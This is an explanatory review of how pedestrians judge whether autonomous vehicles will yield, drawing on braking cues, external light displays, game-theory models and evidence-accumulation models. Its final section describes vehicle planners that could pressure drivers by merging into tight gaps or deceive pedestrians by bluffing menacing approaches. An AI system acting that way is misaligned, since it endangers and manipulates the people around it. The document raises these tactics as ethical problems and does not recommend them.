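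Real drivers do this at every junction, and a pedestrian about to cross the side road has to decide whether a car is slowing for her or for the turn. For example, two cars both approach at 40 km/h and brake at 2 m/s². One slows to 20 km/h for the turn, just as it reaches her crossing point. The other stops 2.5 metres before that point. For simplicity, all distances are along a straight line.

| Distance from her | Turning car | Yielding car |
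|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 40 km/h, $\dot\tau$ = −0.63 | 33 km/h, $\dot\tau$ = −0.44 |
| 10 m | 30 km/h, $\dot\tau$ = −0.72 | 20 km/h, $\dot\tau$ = −0.33 |
| 5 m | 26 km/h, $\dot\tau$ = −0.80 | 11 km/h, $\dot\tau$ = 0 |

Both cars are plainly slowing, so the pedestrian has to judge whether a car is braking enough to stop. The difference is small at first and grows as the cars approach, but the turning car covers the last 10 metres in 1.4 seconds. It is also slow by then, and at about that speed most participants in Leeds mistook a car that wasn't going to stop for one that was giving way. Turning makes the car's image harder to use too, because the car no longer approaches in a straight line.

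People seem able to tell from a slowing vehicle's motion whether it is yielding to them. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee, 2024) tested 30 people wearing headsets and found that they crossed more often when a slowing vehicle was yielding to them than when it wasn't. In *What to rely on* (2023), a laboratory experiment with videos of turning vehicles, the car's distance and the way it drove had the most influence on whether people would cross and how safe they felt.

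Anna Marie Harkin's *Interaction at Intersections* covers turning vehicles more fully, with two laboratory video experiments and one hidden-driver study in real traffic. In the experiments, pedestrians and cyclists responded to videos of turning vehicles whose movements were based on observed human driving. Early, continuous braking went with more confident behaviour and a stronger feeling of safety. Abrupt changes of speed made people more cautious. This fits the table above, where the yielding car has to start braking about 10 metres earlier than the turning one. A car that brakes early and keeps braking is soon moving more slowly than it would need to just to turn.

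Harkin recommends that AVs imitate good human driving, because people already know how to read it. This is reasonable advice for a car that is going to yield, but it doesn't help when a car is turning and won't yield. Even an excellent driver has to slow down for the corner, and a pedestrian could mistake that for yielding.

### What screens and headsets leave out

Nearly all of these results come from videos or virtual streets, which distort some cues more than others. Sripada and colleagues' clips were 1,280 pixels wide. When a car takes up 40 of those pixels, the 3% difference that one second of braking makes to its image is about one pixel. Low resolution may therefore explain some failures to notice gentle braking from far away. It is less likely to explain people's mistake about slow cars, which also occurred with the much sharper Leeds projectors.

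Viewers who saw the sideways-moving car in a flat video also could not look around for the reason for its movement, such as a parked van or a traffic light. On a real street, they might have understood the signal better or found more wrong explanations for it.

Participants in these studies were also in no danger. Schmidt and colleagues told people to act as if they were in a hurry, and participants crossed in front of the car in 82% of 263 opportunities. Four of the other attempts ended in a collision, after which the participant heard a sound and went back to the start. Motional's volunteers did not have to take a step. Both set-ups probably make people look bolder than they are. Harkin's work hints that laboratory studies may miss other reactions too. The effect of a vehicle seeming to drive itself was inconsistent in her laboratory experiments, but in real traffic people watched such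 vehicles more attentively.

Researchers disagree about how closely the methods' results match. Sripada and colleagues cite one comparison in which crossing intentions were only partly comparable across video, virtual reality and hidden-driver studies, and another in which people judged distance and speed in virtual reality much as they did on a road. Both findings can be true, because people may judge a car's distance and speed similarly in both settings but differ in how willing they are to cross in front of it.

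Joshi, Block and colleagues add in *Advancing the State of AV-Vulnerable Road User Interaction* (2023) that research of this kind usually pairs one vehicle with one person. Their examples include Motional's experiment, which one of them, Paul Schmitt, also worked on. On a busy street, a pedestrian may have to divide her attention between a car that is braking for her and another in the next lane that isn't. If the evidence that a car is stopping takes two seconds to build up and she looks away for one of them, it is less useful to her. Early braking is still likely to work better than late braking, since it gives her longer to look, but the percentages measured on a quiet virtual road with a single car probably won't hold.

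## Lights, signs and sounds added to a vehicle's motion

Pedestrians are slow to notice gentle braking from far away, but a light or sign on the front of an AV could show at once that its computer has planned to stop. Researchers call such displays external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs), a term that also covers sounds meant for people outside the vehicle.

De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, summarise the usual argument for external displays: eye contact and gestures keep encounters between drivers and pedestrians safe, but an AV may have nobody in the driver's seat, so a display should fill the "social interaction void". Drivers rarely gesture to pedestrians, so the void may be smaller than this argument assumes. By mid-2019, a survey of the literature had found 70 designs for external interfaces, including light strips, text, moving eyes, a smile and spoken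 messages.

### What a display can show

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Driving mode | A steady light while the computer is driving |
| Detection of a person | The words "Pedestrian Detected" |
| Next manoeuvre | A strip of light that pulses when the car is yielding |
| Advice | A sign reading "WALK" |

Advice to pedestrians is riskier than other messages. A car's computer has good information about its own plans, but whether it is safe to cross also depends on everyone else in the street. A car in the near lane may stop and display "WALK" while a human driver in the next lane keeps going. Someone else may also see the sign and think it is meant for them. De Winter and Dodou report that, for these reasons, human-factors experts and guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) suggest that displays should not give instructions. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026)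 uses eye tracking in a virtual-reality experiment with several lanes of traffic to study how displays interfere with crossing.

The argument for advice is that people understand it. Pedestrians who can read the language need no training to understand text such as "WALK", and pedestrian traffic lights already tell people when to cross. De Winter and Dodou accept that a car could do the same if it could establish that crossing was safe. But a pedestrian light is paired with a red light that stops traffic, and a single car can't stop traffic in the other lanes.

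People also confuse signals about what they should do with signals about the car itself. Participants in various experiments have misread the word "GO", arrows and a red lamp this way. A red lamp on the front of a car could mean that the car is stopping or that the pedestrian should. Many designers choose cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, though some shades look green.

### Light and braking on a test track

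Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, varied both a display and a vehicle's braking. On a test track in Braunschweig, Germany, 43 people crossed a lane 5.2 metres wide in front of an electric van. They had been told the van was driving itself, but a driver sat hidden behind darkened windows. The van approached at 30 km/h. In six of the eight trials, it stopped 7.5 metres from the pedestrian's path, braking either early (from 27.5 metres away, at 1.73 m/s²) or late (from 20 metres, at 2.77 m/s²).

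A cyan strip under the van's windscreen either stayed off, shone steadily to show that the van was driving itself, or began to pulse at 27.5 metres to show that it was yielding. The researchers explained the lights beforehand and asked people to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding. Everyone wore ear muffs because the sound of the electric van slowing down could have revealed that it was braking.

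On average, people set off 1.52 seconds after the van began to brake when the light pulsed, 2.50 seconds when there was no light, and 2.66 seconds when it shone steadily. In the late-braking trials, the researchers started the clock when the van was 7.5 metres closer, which at 30 km/h is 0.9 seconds later, so the shorter times in those trials don't necessarily mean that people reacted faster. The last column of the table corrects for this by counting from when the van passed the 27.5-metre mark.

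| | From start of braking | From the 27.5 m mark |
|---|---|---|
| No light, early braking | 3.06 s | 3.06 s |
| No light, late braking | 1.94 s | 2.84 s |
| Pulsing light, early braking | 1.96 s | 1.96 s |
| Pulsing light, late braking | 1.08 s | 1.98 s |

People set off about two seconds after the light began to pulse, whether the van braked at once or waited almost a second. Lau and colleagues call the van's motion a decisive factor in when people crossed, but here the light seems to have set the timing. In the late-braking trials with the pulsing light, seven people set off before the van began to brake. They came to no harm because the van then yielded, as the light had signaled.

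People trusted the van most when it braked early and pulsed its light. They rated its behaviour as less safe with a steady light than with no light (4.42 against 4.88 on a seven-point scale), probably because they were waiting for the light to pulse. Once people have learned that a yielding car pulses its light, they may misread a car that yields without doing so.

The explanations and five practice runs probably helped the light work as well as it did. Lau and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which displays made no significant difference to when people set off, though in one, people did cross earlier when the researchers had explained the display.

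### When the display is wrong

*Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reports an earlier online experiment in which 149 people watched videos of a small car and a bus approaching through a shared space. The vehicle either braked almost to a stop or kept going at 30 km/h. In some of the videos where it kept going, its light pulsed to signal, falsely, that it was yielding. Each video ended with the vehicle 11 metres away, and people then rated their willingness to cross from 1 to 7. The ratings differed little between the two vehicles, so the table averages them.

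| | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle yields | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Vehicle does not yield | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

The pulsing light raised willingness to cross by just under two points, whether or not the vehicle was slowing. People were almost as willing to cross in front of a vehicle that showed the light without slowing as in front of one that braked without a light. At the end of the video, the vehicle that wasn't slowing was 1.3 seconds away and could still have stopped in time, but only by braking at more than 3 m/s².

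On average, people gave weight to both the motion and the light. But their answers varied more when the light was false, and those who said the light had helped them decide were much more willing to cross (a correlation of 0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus). Apparently some people followed the light and others followed the motion. The researchers excluded 29 people who had not noticed changes in the vehicles' motion or weren't sure about them. These people had the most reason to rely on the light, so the experiment may understate how often a false light would mislead people.

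Other experiments disagree about whether people follow a car's motion or its light when the two conflict. Lau and colleagues describe a study by Dey and colleagues (2020) with a real car, in which people mainly followed the motion. Kaleefathullah and colleagues found the opposite in virtual reality. According to de Winter and Dodou, participants in that study met AVs with a light strip that came on when the car was going to stop. At the 19th encounter the strip came on but the car didn't stop, and many people stepped into the road or walked under the virtual car.

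Experience and the lack of danger in virtual reality may each explain part of the difference. Kaleefathullah's participants had 18 encounters in which to learn to rely on the strip. If experience is the main cause, each failure of a more reliable display will be more dangerous, because fewer people will still be checking the car's motion.

A light can mislead pedestrians even when it works properly. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might miss one pedestrian but stop for another farther on, so the first could wrongly take the car's light to mean that it will stop for them.

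A designer could prevent some errors by wiring the light to the brakes, as in the front brake lights some researchers have proposed. But such a light can't come on before the car brakes, and it would also come on when the car slows for a corner. A display saves the most time when it comes on before the braking is visible, but the pedestrian can't yet check it against the car's motion at that point.

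### Showing that a car is unsure

Displaying a car's uncertainty might reduce over-trust. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this with 26 people in virtual reality. A car with no visible driver approached at night on a two-lane street without a crossing. It always stopped, then projected a green zebra crossing onto the road.

In two of the four conditions, the car braked steadily and a screen on the front displayed "Pedestrian Detected" and a confidence of 90% or 20%. In the other two, the car conveyed its confidence by braking unevenly. To show high confidence, it slowed from 40 to 14 km/h, sped up gently to 22 km/h and then stopped. To show low confidence, it slowed sharply to 7 km/h and sped up to 25 km/h before stopping. The researchers did not explain either method beforehand.

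People found the screen easier to notice and more intuitive, and 19 of the 26 preferred it. The uneven braking was least intuitive when it was meant to show low confidence. Seven people took it for hesitation or uncertainty, but others thought the system had an error, or the car was changing its mind or confused. The assumption of efficiency would predict this, because slowing down and speeding up again is a poor way to carry out any single plan, so the observer has to look for an explanation, and several fit. Speeding up towards a pedestrian also normally means that a driver isn't going to yield.

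Four people mistook the percentage on the screen for the battery level, and one at first thought it was an advertisement. Some who understood the percentage couldn't see how to use it. One participant said they would feel insecure even at 95%, and another only wanted to know whether to cross.

People also felt safer and trusted the car more with the screen, but the experiment can't show that the percentage was the reason, because the car with the screen also braked smoothly while the other braked unevenly. No condition combined smooth braking with a blank screen. Even when the screen showed 20%, people on average rated the car as more certain than when it braked unevenly, so they seem to have judged its confidence partly from how it drove.

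### Whether cars need displays

The strongest argument against displays is that pedestrians manage without them. In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore and colleagues (2019) report a study in everyday traffic of a car with a hidden driver and no display. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing unusual, but all of them crossed in front of the car. The researchers conclude that a car's motion "may suffice" in routine encounters.

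This applies only to routine encounters, and displays, like hand waves, would be most useful in the few encounters where motion isn't enough. Although everyone crossed, they might have crossed sooner with a display. De Winter and Dodou argue that displays could save time in this way because an AV has definite plans that it can show before they affect its motion. Human drivers have no comparable way to show that they are about to slow down. De Winter and Dodou add that unclear motion contributes to a large share of today's accidents between vehicles and pedestrians.

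Laboratory results mostly favour displays. In a virtual-reality experiment by de Clercq and colleagues (2019), participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, 2026) reports that participants responded as intended 65% of the time without a display and 74% to 79% of the time with one of four displays. A U.S. Department of Transportation summary, *Laboratory-based Tests Suggest the Use of External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), also concludes from laboratory tests that displays help pedestrians understand an automated vehicle's status and intentions.

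The few results from real traffic are less encouraging. De Winter and Dodou cite one study in which pedestrians often didn't notice the display, and another in which they looked at vehicles with a display no more often than at those without one. Some people have mistaken light strips for sensors. Participants in laboratory studies have little else to watch and often already know what the light means.

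On this evidence, displays can save a prepared pedestrian about a second, but it is doubtful whether they help an unprepared one on a busy street. They should be most useful where motion is ambiguous, as when a car approaches slowly but isn't going to stop. However, a light that pulses only when the car is yielding does little in that case. In the online experiment, people were no more cautious when a non-yielding vehicle showed a steady light than when it had no light. To warn people, a display would need a distinct signal for "not yielding".

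Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, propose switching the display on only when an encounter calls for it. Their program estimates who is likely to go first by calculating

$$a=\frac{2(d-vT)}{T^2}$$

where $T$ is the time the car needs to reach the point where the two paths cross, $d$ is the pedestrian's distance from that point and $v$ is her speed. The result, $a$, is the steady acceleration that would bring her there at the same moment as the car. Suppose the car is four seconds away and she is walking at 1.3 m/s. If she is 10 metres from the point, $a$ is 0.6 m/s², so she would have to speed up a good deal and will probably wait. If she is 2 metres from it, $a$ is −0.4 m/s² and she will probably go first. At 6 metres, $a$ is only 0.1 m/s², and she could do either.

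The program makes the same calculation from the pedestrian's side and checks whether the two likely choices conflict, as they do when both sides seem about to wait. In virtual reality, this display made crossing more efficient and distracted people's gaze less than one that came on at a fixed distance. The drawback of a selective display is that if a car sometimes yields with its light off, people can't tell whether a dark display means the car will drive on.

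### Displays on the road

Waymo displays signals on the roof dome of its robotaxis (driverless vehicles that carry paying passengers), which also houses a lidar, or laser sensor. The company added moving lights to the dome so that riders could find their car, for instance by their initials (Waymo, 2020). It also describes an icon that shows other road users, such as a cyclist about to pass the door, when a rider is getting in or out (Waymo, 2023).

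TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions* describes two further messages for pedestrians. Moving grey and white rectangles mean the car is yielding, and a yellow pedestrian symbol means someone is crossing. The yellow symbol could also help a driver behind who can't see the person in front of the car. Neither is an instruction to cross, so both are consistent with the ISO guidance. In November 2024, Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* again listed icons that show pedestrians the car is yielding, but gave no figures on how many people understand them. Pedestrians have to learn what the rectangles in particular mean.

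No standard yet specifies what such displays should look like. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon propose comparing designs with 223 questions in seven categories: standardisation, cost, accessibility, ease of understanding, range of information, position on the vehicle and readability. Each category is worth up to 10 points. They tried the method on the four displays from de Clercq's experiment and on vehicle motion alone.

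| Design | Share of possible points |
|---|---|
| Motion alone | 50.3% |
| Text ("Walk" / "Don't Walk") | 46.2% |
| Front brake lights | 45.5% |
| Smile | 45.0% |
| Sweeping light strip | 41.4% |

Motion ranked first because it received full marks in three categories, for costing nothing extra, needing no new standard and involving the whole vehicle. In the other four categories, it scored 5.2 points out of 40, compared with 9.7 for the text display. Both scores are low mainly because the method gives no points where data are missing. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon found figures on understanding only for adult pedestrians, and almost nothing on how well people can read displays in rain, in fog or from different distances.

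They recommend combining deliberately designed motion with text. But none of their seven categories covers what people do when a display contradicts the car's motion. Displays also score higher under their method if they address the pedestrian directly, so the best-scoring display gives the kind of instruction that the ISO guidance advises against.

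## Deciding who goes first

Early braking or a light can show a pedestrian that a car is going to yield, but these signals don't determine whether it should yield. When either side could go first, the best choice for each depends on what the other will do. Researchers study these encounters with game theory, the mathematics of interdependent decisions, and with psychological models of how one person decides.

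### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves, both lose far more. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to analyse how pedestrians would behave around autonomous vehicles.

Suppose a woman and a car are on course to reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment. Each can go or yield. Yielding means losing five seconds. A collision counts as losing 100 seconds, which is far too low but keeps the numbers easy to read. Each cell gives her result first and the car's second.

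| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −5 |
| **She yields** | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

She should yield if she is sure the car will go, and go if she is sure it will yield. The same is true for the car. So there are two stable outcomes, and in each, one side goes and the other yields. Game theorists call them Nash equilibria, because neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. Nothing in the table favours either outcome.

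There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. If the car goes with probability $p$, going costs her $100p$ seconds on average and yielding costs her 5. The two are equal when

$$100p=5,\qquad p=0.05$$

The car's calculation is identical, so each side goes 5% of the time. Both go, and collide, in one encounter in 400. Exactly one goes in 9.5% of encounters, and in the other 90% both yield and end up in a stand-off. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) point out in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that two polite road users who keep trying to yield can be almost as dangerous as two pushy ones, because they get closer together without settling who goes first.

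If she knows that the car always yields, she loses nothing by going, so she always goes and the car loses five seconds every time. With enough people like her, the car never moves, which is the freezing robot problem on a street. A small doubt would be enough to make her wait. In this table, she should wait if the chance of the car going is above 5%. If a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, she should wait if that chance is above one in 200,000.

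In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probability of going depends on the other side's losses. Suppose the pedestrian would lose 1,000 seconds in a collision and the car still only 100. She goes as often as before, but the car now goes only 0.5% of the time. The more vulnerable she is, the more often the car gives way. Real streets mostly work the other way round. In his summary of his article *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball writes that on most streets pedestrians invariably yield to cars, even when they have the right of way. That looks more like a custom that selects one of the two stable outcomes than like two sides choosing at random.

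### Would pedestrians exploit cautious cars?

Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians yield today because a driver might be drunk, distracted or reckless. An AV is never drunk and always obeys the law, so pedestrians in dense city centres could cross wherever they liked and cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing the passenger's experience to a drive through a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". An AV might also cut in front of another, since the other would reliably brake.

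Planners could respond by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and enforcing jaywalking rules, or they could accept the change and give more streets to pedestrians. Boing Boing's *Game theory* (2017) quotes another scenario, in which people keep driving themselves because they value the advantage over pedestrians more than being able to check email on the way to work.

In HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball describes this argument as a structured way to consider several possible outcomes and "certainly not a prediction", though commentators have often treated it as a forecast. The argument also assumes that the car sees the pedestrian in time and is going slowly enough to stop. According to The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, Millard-Ball also notes in his paper that pedestrians may not be able to tell which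 cars are driving themselves while the technology spreads gradually.

That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop for someone who stepped out, and AVs would always stop. If a tenth of the cars have human drivers and all cars look alike, the chance that the next one fails to stop is one in 10,000. That is still 20 times the level at which the woman who considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds should wait. A few human drivers would deter pedestrians from stepping out in front of the AVs around them too, unless distinctive sensors or a sign showed which cars were driving themselves.

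The pedestrian also has to believe that AVs almost never fail, which may take some experience. During trials of automated minibuses in European cities, some pedestrians appeared to learn within a few days that the vehicles always stopped, and someone stepped out deliberately about once every three hours. The game's logic seems sound, but it applies to people who have learned that the car will always stop and who care only about time and collisions. Its table leaves out courtesy, embarrassment and the car in the next lane.

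### Playing chicken one step at a time

A game with a single decision leaves most encounters unsettled, whereas real road users can keep adjusting as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) therefore spreads the game over a series of turns. In its "sequential chicken" model, a pedestrian and a vehicle move towards the same point, each along its own line of squares. On every turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They can't steer, stop or communicate in any other way.

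Let $y$ and $x$ be the number of squares that the vehicle and the pedestrian still have to cover. The four combinations of speeds lead to four new positions, and each turn is a game of chicken in which the payoffs are the values of those positions:

$$v(y,x)=\text{value of}\begin{pmatrix}v(y-1,x-1)&v(y-1,x-2)\\ v(y-2,x-1)&v(y-2,x-2)\end{pmatrix}$$

The value of a position is what each side can expect if both play as well as possible from then on. A computer solves the equation for this value backwards, starting from the positions where someone has got through or both have collided.

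A fast step in this game is an implicit signal because it both moves the pedestrian closer to the other side of the road and shows that she has not yielded. In the basic model, each side knows the other's payoffs, so the step reveals nothing about her character. On a real street, where neither side knows the other's payoffs, a fast step is also evidence of resolve, because someone who hates waiting or has little fear of a collision is more likely to take it.

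As long as the two are level, each yields with a probability that rises as they get closer. Once one slows down and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first. Fox and his co-authors' main result is that when position is the only signal, the best strategies for both sides must leave some chance of a collision, which they take as a reason to look for other signals.

The probability of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half because the rules don't let either side stop. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, count it as a collision if both sides are within one square of the crossing point. When both are three squares away, they collide at once if both move fast, and if both move slowly, every further choice leads to a collision. They can avoid one only if one side moves fast and the other slowly. Neither knows what the other will choose, so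 each can do little better than toss a coin.

In the model Camara and Fox (2022) present in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, the side that would suffer more in a collision yields more often. This matches real streets better than the single-decision table does. They add that buying a heavy car can therefore be rational for a driver in a hurry, but stops being rational once everyone else has bought one.

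### What the experiments measured

The model doesn't specify how much people dislike a collision compared with losing time, so Fox and his colleagues tried to measure it. Camara, Romano and colleagues ran the first experiment, in which 16 people played sequential chicken in pairs as a board game. Each player started ten squares from the crossing and secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2 on every turn. In some rounds the winner got two chocolates and the loser got one, but neither got any if they collided. The best estimate was that players wanted to save time and gave no weight to collisions. They collided more often when there were chocolates to win.

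Next, pairs of people walked towards a shared crossing point while a laser scanner tracked them. Only 11% of their actions departed from the model's best strategy, but they seemed to treat a collision as about as bad as a three-second delay. Camara and Fox suggest that people who know they are in a safe laboratory treat the encounter as a competition.

Camara, Dickinson and Fox then moved the game into virtual reality in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle* (2021). Eleven people met a car that approached at 30 km/h and could slow to 15 km/h but never stopped. They crossed first in six of 55 encounters. The best estimate now gave no weight to time, so the data put no upper limit on how much weight people gave to avoiding a collision. Most people slowed down soon after seeing the car and let it pass, which the researchers say is not the best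 way to play. In a later experiment, six people met a smaller vehicle that could slow to 4 km/h, and they crossed first in 34% of encounters.

Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real vehicle. It carried one passenger, who could cut the motor at any time, and its top speed was 0.2 m/s. To match that pace, the 27 participants had to put one foot on every floor tile, which made them about 3.5 times slower than usual. Each participant crossed 20 times. The vehicle played sequential chicken as if a collision were as bad as a 100-second delay, but the pedestrians' behaviour fitted a delay of three seconds.

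| Setting | Estimated cost of a collision |
|---|---|
| Board game | None |
| Two people walking | About 3 seconds |
| Car in virtual reality | No upper limit found |
| Real vehicle at 0.2 m/s | 3 seconds |

These figures reflect how safe each setting felt more than how people value their lives. In three of the crossings with the real vehicle, the passenger had to make an emergency stop. All three pedestrians said they had been testing the passenger's reactions and would otherwise have been less aggressive. Soni and Fox also suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of having a vehicle close to them, which is a much smaller harm than an injury.

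The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but this shows little about how assertive they were, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest even. How their yielding changed with distance is more informative. As the distance fell from four metres to one, they yielded more often, much as the model predicts. Below one metre, the model's probability of yielding approaches one half, but almost everyone in the experiment yielded because, unlike the model's players, they could stop.

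Almost any theory of caution would predict a curve that rises as a vehicle gets closer, so such a curve is not strong evidence that people are playing an equilibrium. Soni and Fox did not fit any rival theories, and they acknowledge that others may do better.

### Gathering evidence until it is enough

Psychologists have a different account of the same hesitation. In an evidence-accumulation model, such as the drift-diffusion model that Trommler and colleagues fitted to people's detection of braking, the pedestrian is not calculating probabilities for a contest but gathering evidence until she has enough to act on. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 publications that apply such models to traffic, and write the basic form as

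$$dD=v\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

$D$ is the evidence so far, $v$ is the drift rate, and the last term adds random noise of strength $\sigma$. In traffic, the drift rate changes as the vehicle approaches.

To see how this works, leave out the noise and suppose that the drift equals the car's time to arrival minus four seconds. The pedestrian sets off when $D$ reaches 1.5. If a car at constant speed is six seconds away, the drift starts at 2 and falls by one every second, so after $t$ seconds

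$$D=2t-\tfrac{1}{2}t^2$$

This reaches 1.5 after one second, and she goes. If the car starts five seconds away, $D$ peaks at 0.5 and then falls, so she waits. If that car then brakes, its time to arrival increases, the drift turns positive, and she may set off before it has stopped. The noise explains why the same person sometimes accepts a five-second gap and sometimes doesn't.

The model therefore produces two waves of crossings, one soon after the car appears and another once its braking is clear. Tian and colleagues saw both waves in the Leeds laboratory. An external display is also easy to add to the model. In one of the models that Bontje and colleagues review, a display had the same effect on crossing times as a fixed increase in the evidence.

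Evidence accumulation also explains some details of timing. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022) studied drivers deciding whether to turn left in front of oncoming traffic. Drivers accepted larger gaps more often, and took longer to decide when the oncoming car was further away in time. A person with more time can wait for more evidence, and modellers represent this by lowering the evidence threshold as the time to arrival shrinks. But in a later study with oncoming cars that sped up or slowed down, a falling threshold did not improve the model's fit.

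Bontje and colleagues conclude that accumulation models often describe response timing better than a fixed delay or a simple cut-off, but don't consistently outperform other kinds of model. In one comparison of crossings in front of yielding cars, an accumulation model reused without refitting matched the data in fewer conditions than a model with a perceptual cut-off. Most of the publications did not test their models on new data, and most of those that estimated parameters pooled all their participants. The reviewers disclose that 23 of the 28 publications share at least one author with their review.

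Pedestrians also make more than one decision when crossing. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) lists ten patterns that a realistic model should reproduce, including a change of strategy in heavy traffic. When no gap is long enough to cross the whole road, people tend to switch to a "rolling" crossing, adapting to the gaps as they go.

### Putting the two accounts together

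Game theory explains why each side cares about the other's choice, and evidence accumulation explains how long a person takes to act. *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. The researchers started with five things that drivers and pedestrians do, then added psychological assumptions to a simple model until the model reproduced all five.

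| Assumptions in the model | Behaviour it could produce |
|---|---|
| Each side looks half a second ahead | Pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a yielding car, and set off before it has stopped |
| Each also estimates the other's intent | In some versions, pedestrians also hesitate in front of a car that isn't yielding |
| Each also values the whole encounter | Drivers stop short to encourage a pedestrian, or speed up a little to claim priority |
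| Perception is noisy | Pedestrians hesitate in front of a car that isn't yielding, even in versions that could not produce this before |

The third row shows how an implicit signal can arise from self-interest. The program simulates a driver who has decided to yield and wants the encounter to end quickly. It calculates that the pedestrian is more likely to go if the car brakes harder than necessary, so the car stops short. The program has no explicit instruction to communicate, just as Dragan and Srinivasa's planner had none to exaggerate a reach.

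The noise in the last row means that a pedestrian is as likely to overestimate the time to arrival as to underestimate it. Only an overestimate can get her hit, so she slows down to be safe.

Markkula and colleagues then added evidence accumulation and compared the models with 7,200 trials in which 60 people crossed a virtual road. The final model needed all of these parts to produce every behaviour, and it also predicted the outcomes of encounters in a second set of data. This is evidence against sequential chicken as a full account of how pedestrians behave, but not against its central point that each side responds to what it expects the other to do.

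### Cars that plan for a driver's response

A planner can use the same idea to choose a car's movements. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) observe that an AV affects other drivers whether or not its designers account for this. Their planner, unlike the conventional ones that got stuck in crowds, predicts how a human driver will respond to each action the AV might take and chooses the one with the best overall result.

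This requires one optimisation inside another:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}\;R_R\big(u_R,\,u_H^*(u_R)\big),\qquad u_H^*(u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}\;R_H(u_R,u_H)$$

Here $u_R$ is the AV's plan for the next few moments and $u_H$ is the human driver's. The reward functions $R_R$ and $R_H$ score how well the plans turn out for the AV and the driver, respectively. For each plan the AV considers, the inner problem on the right finds the driver's best reply. The outer problem then chooses the plan that, combined with that reply, gives the AV the highest reward. The researchers learned $R_H$ from recordings of people driving, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's apparent goals from their behaviour. The AV carries out the first step of its plan and then plans again.

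In simulation, the car merged in front of a human driver because it predicted that the driver would brake to make room. At an intersection where the goal was for the human to go first, the car backed up slightly. The program contained no rule for signalling, but another driver would easily recognise the movement as an offer to let them go first. In a user study with a driving simulator, people tended to respond as the car had planned.

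The method assumes that the other driver sees what the AV is doing and gives the best reply to it. In the game of chicken, the best reply to an AV that goes is to yield, so an AV that only minimizes its own delay will always go. This is dangerous because the other driver may not have noticed the AV, or may be making the same calculation. With the values in the table, going is worthwhile only if the other driver yields more than 95% of the time.

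In a follow-up, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh and her colleagues gave the car's planner an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty about what kind of driver it was dealing with. The car then nudged towards the next lane or inched forward at an intersection and watched how the driver responded. An attentive driver would brake and a distracted one would not, so the car learned whether it was safe to continue.

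Other researchers doubt that human drivers respond so rationally. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior*, drop that assumption and model two merging drivers who communicate through their movements and respond to the risk they perceive. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* likewise argues for going beyond game theory and beyond models in which only one road user influences the other. Most of the evidence for planners of this general kind also comes from computer tests. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, reviewed about 400 publications on AVs that coordinate with others and found that researchers still evaluate them mainly in simulation, on selected benchmarks and on recorded data.

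### Informing and pressuring

A planner that chooses its actions for their effect on people can inform a person, by changing what she believes the car will do, or pressure her, by making one of her options worse. In the game's table, informing her changes her estimate of which column she is in, while pressuring her lowers the numbers in the row that the car doesn't want her to choose.

An autonomous car that backs up at an intersection accurately signals to the other driver that it will wait. Taking its own turn promptly also informs people of its intent, without taking anyone else's right of way. Merging into a tight gap forces the driver behind to brake or collide, even if he understands the car's intent perfectly. Inching forward to test another driver's reaction falls between informing and forcing, since it barely inconveniences an attentive driver but experiments on him.

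A car can also bluff by creeping towards a pedestrian it would never hit. This is deception, because it works only while she misunderstands the car's intent. People who meet the same cars every day will probably learn to ignore it. Sequential chicken requires a real threat instead, but Camara and Fox call it "undesirable and unethical" to program a car to cause an occasional collision, and warn that the law might treat a resulting death as murder rather than an accident.

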